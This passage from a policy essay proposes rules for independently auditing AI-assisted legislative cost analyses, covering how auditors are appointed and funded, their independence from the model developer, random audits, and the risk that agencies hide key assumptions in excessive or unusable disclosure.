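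For the adverse review, an analyst for the bill's opponents could get the package a week before publication and write two pages of objections, with a way to test each one where possible. The reviewer should also look for invented references and misread laws. The author would reply once, and the legislature would print both the objections and the reply. A longer exchange is probably unnecessary, since a single critique gave nearly all the benefit in Elasky and colleagues' debate experiments.

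A legislature cannot force a think tank or lobby group to produce a package, but its committees can decline to cite numbers that come without one.

### Who appoints and pays the auditor

Sam Laidlaw, who led the inquiry into the West Coast franchise, sat on the transport department's board and had attended the meeting that approved the invitation to bidders. He disclosed this, and his findings were severe. But his report lists limits on his work. He had no power to demand documents, the department did not supply requested emails in time, and it told his team not to ask officials about their personal responsibility. The department also redacted the report before publication.

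An auditor of AI-written analyses would need a legal right to obtain the disclosure package and to publish its findings without the government's permission. A national audit office that answers to the legislature is the natural body to appoint the auditor. Legislators can also put pressure on auditors, so the office should have a budget fixed for several years and not need a minister's approval for each audit.

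Letting the author choose and pay the auditor is riskier. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their emissions.

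The same system could work here, with agencies paying a standard fee into a fund and the audit office drawing auditors by lot from a qualified list. The fund could also cover small groups that cannot afford the fee, so that rich lobbies don't dominate. Repeating an audit is harder than repeating a pollution measurement, because nobody can measure the true effect of most laws. But the office could test auditors with analyses that contain planted errors. Britain's energy department already trains its checkers on a sabotaged model, according to the Government Analysis Function.

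Separate rules should keep the auditor independent of the language model's developer. The developer should have no say in choosing the auditor, and the auditor should not own shares in the developer or rely only on the developer's models for checking. The government also needs to secure access rights before it buys the system. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* tells public bodies to state their transparency expectations when they invite bids. They could also require the supplier to keep the model version available for, say, three years.

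### High stakes and short deadlines

The AQuA Book recommends more checking when an analysis is complex, uses a new method or has a large effect on the public. For an internal briefing, a second person's review may be enough. The child benefit analysis should have full disclosure and an auditor who reruns the code, checks the claims that most affect the result and checks a sample of the rest. For a law as large as the 2025 reconciliation act, a separate team should also rebuild the main estimates with its own data.

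A strict threshold would tempt agencies to split a large programme into several small ones. Random audits below the threshold would reduce the temptation. If the audit office picked one in 20 small analyses, an agency that published 50 a year would have a 92 percent chance of at least one audit.

Sometimes a vote comes before an audit can finish. The AQuA Book allows analysts to skip steps in urgent work if the need outweighs the risk of poor quality, and asks them to state what they did not check. This is sensible for relief payments in a recession, when waiting would do more harm than a rough estimate. The West Coast competition was different because the government had largely created the deadline itself.

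When there is no emergency, the legislature should postpone the vote or use an estimate simple enough to check in a day, such as the number of children multiplied by the payment, with a wide range for the claim rate. It could also start the benefit in a few counties while the audit continues. If it proceeds with an unaudited analysis, it should label every copy "unaudited" and include the date the audit is due.

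### Complying without informing anyone

The transport department saw the risk in keeping its franchise model from bidders, but feared they would challenge the model if they saw it. It gave them a one-page "ready reckoner" instead, and they still could not reliably predict how large a loan the department would demand. Disclosure has also been inadequate in Australia, where government agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many of these statements are hard to find or tell readers little.

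Language models also make it easier for an agency to hide an important assumption by disclosing too much. An agency could publish 5,000 pages of prompts, logs and automatically written documentation, which would take one person more than four working weeks to read at two minutes a page. It would be better to limit the summary to ten pages than to limit the total length, because a total limit would encourage agencies to leave things out. Each number in the summary should link to the line of code or passage that supports it. The auditor could then pick five numbers at random and try to trace each one within an hour.

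Published code can be useless if it needs a file that outsiders cannot get. Even the open Yale and PSL tax models depend on a restricted file. An agency acting in bad faith could publish code that runs on invented sample data and prints a meaningless total. The person who tests the code should therefore report whether it reproduced the published result, and with which data. If it ran only on sample data, the legislature should treat the estimate as unaudited.
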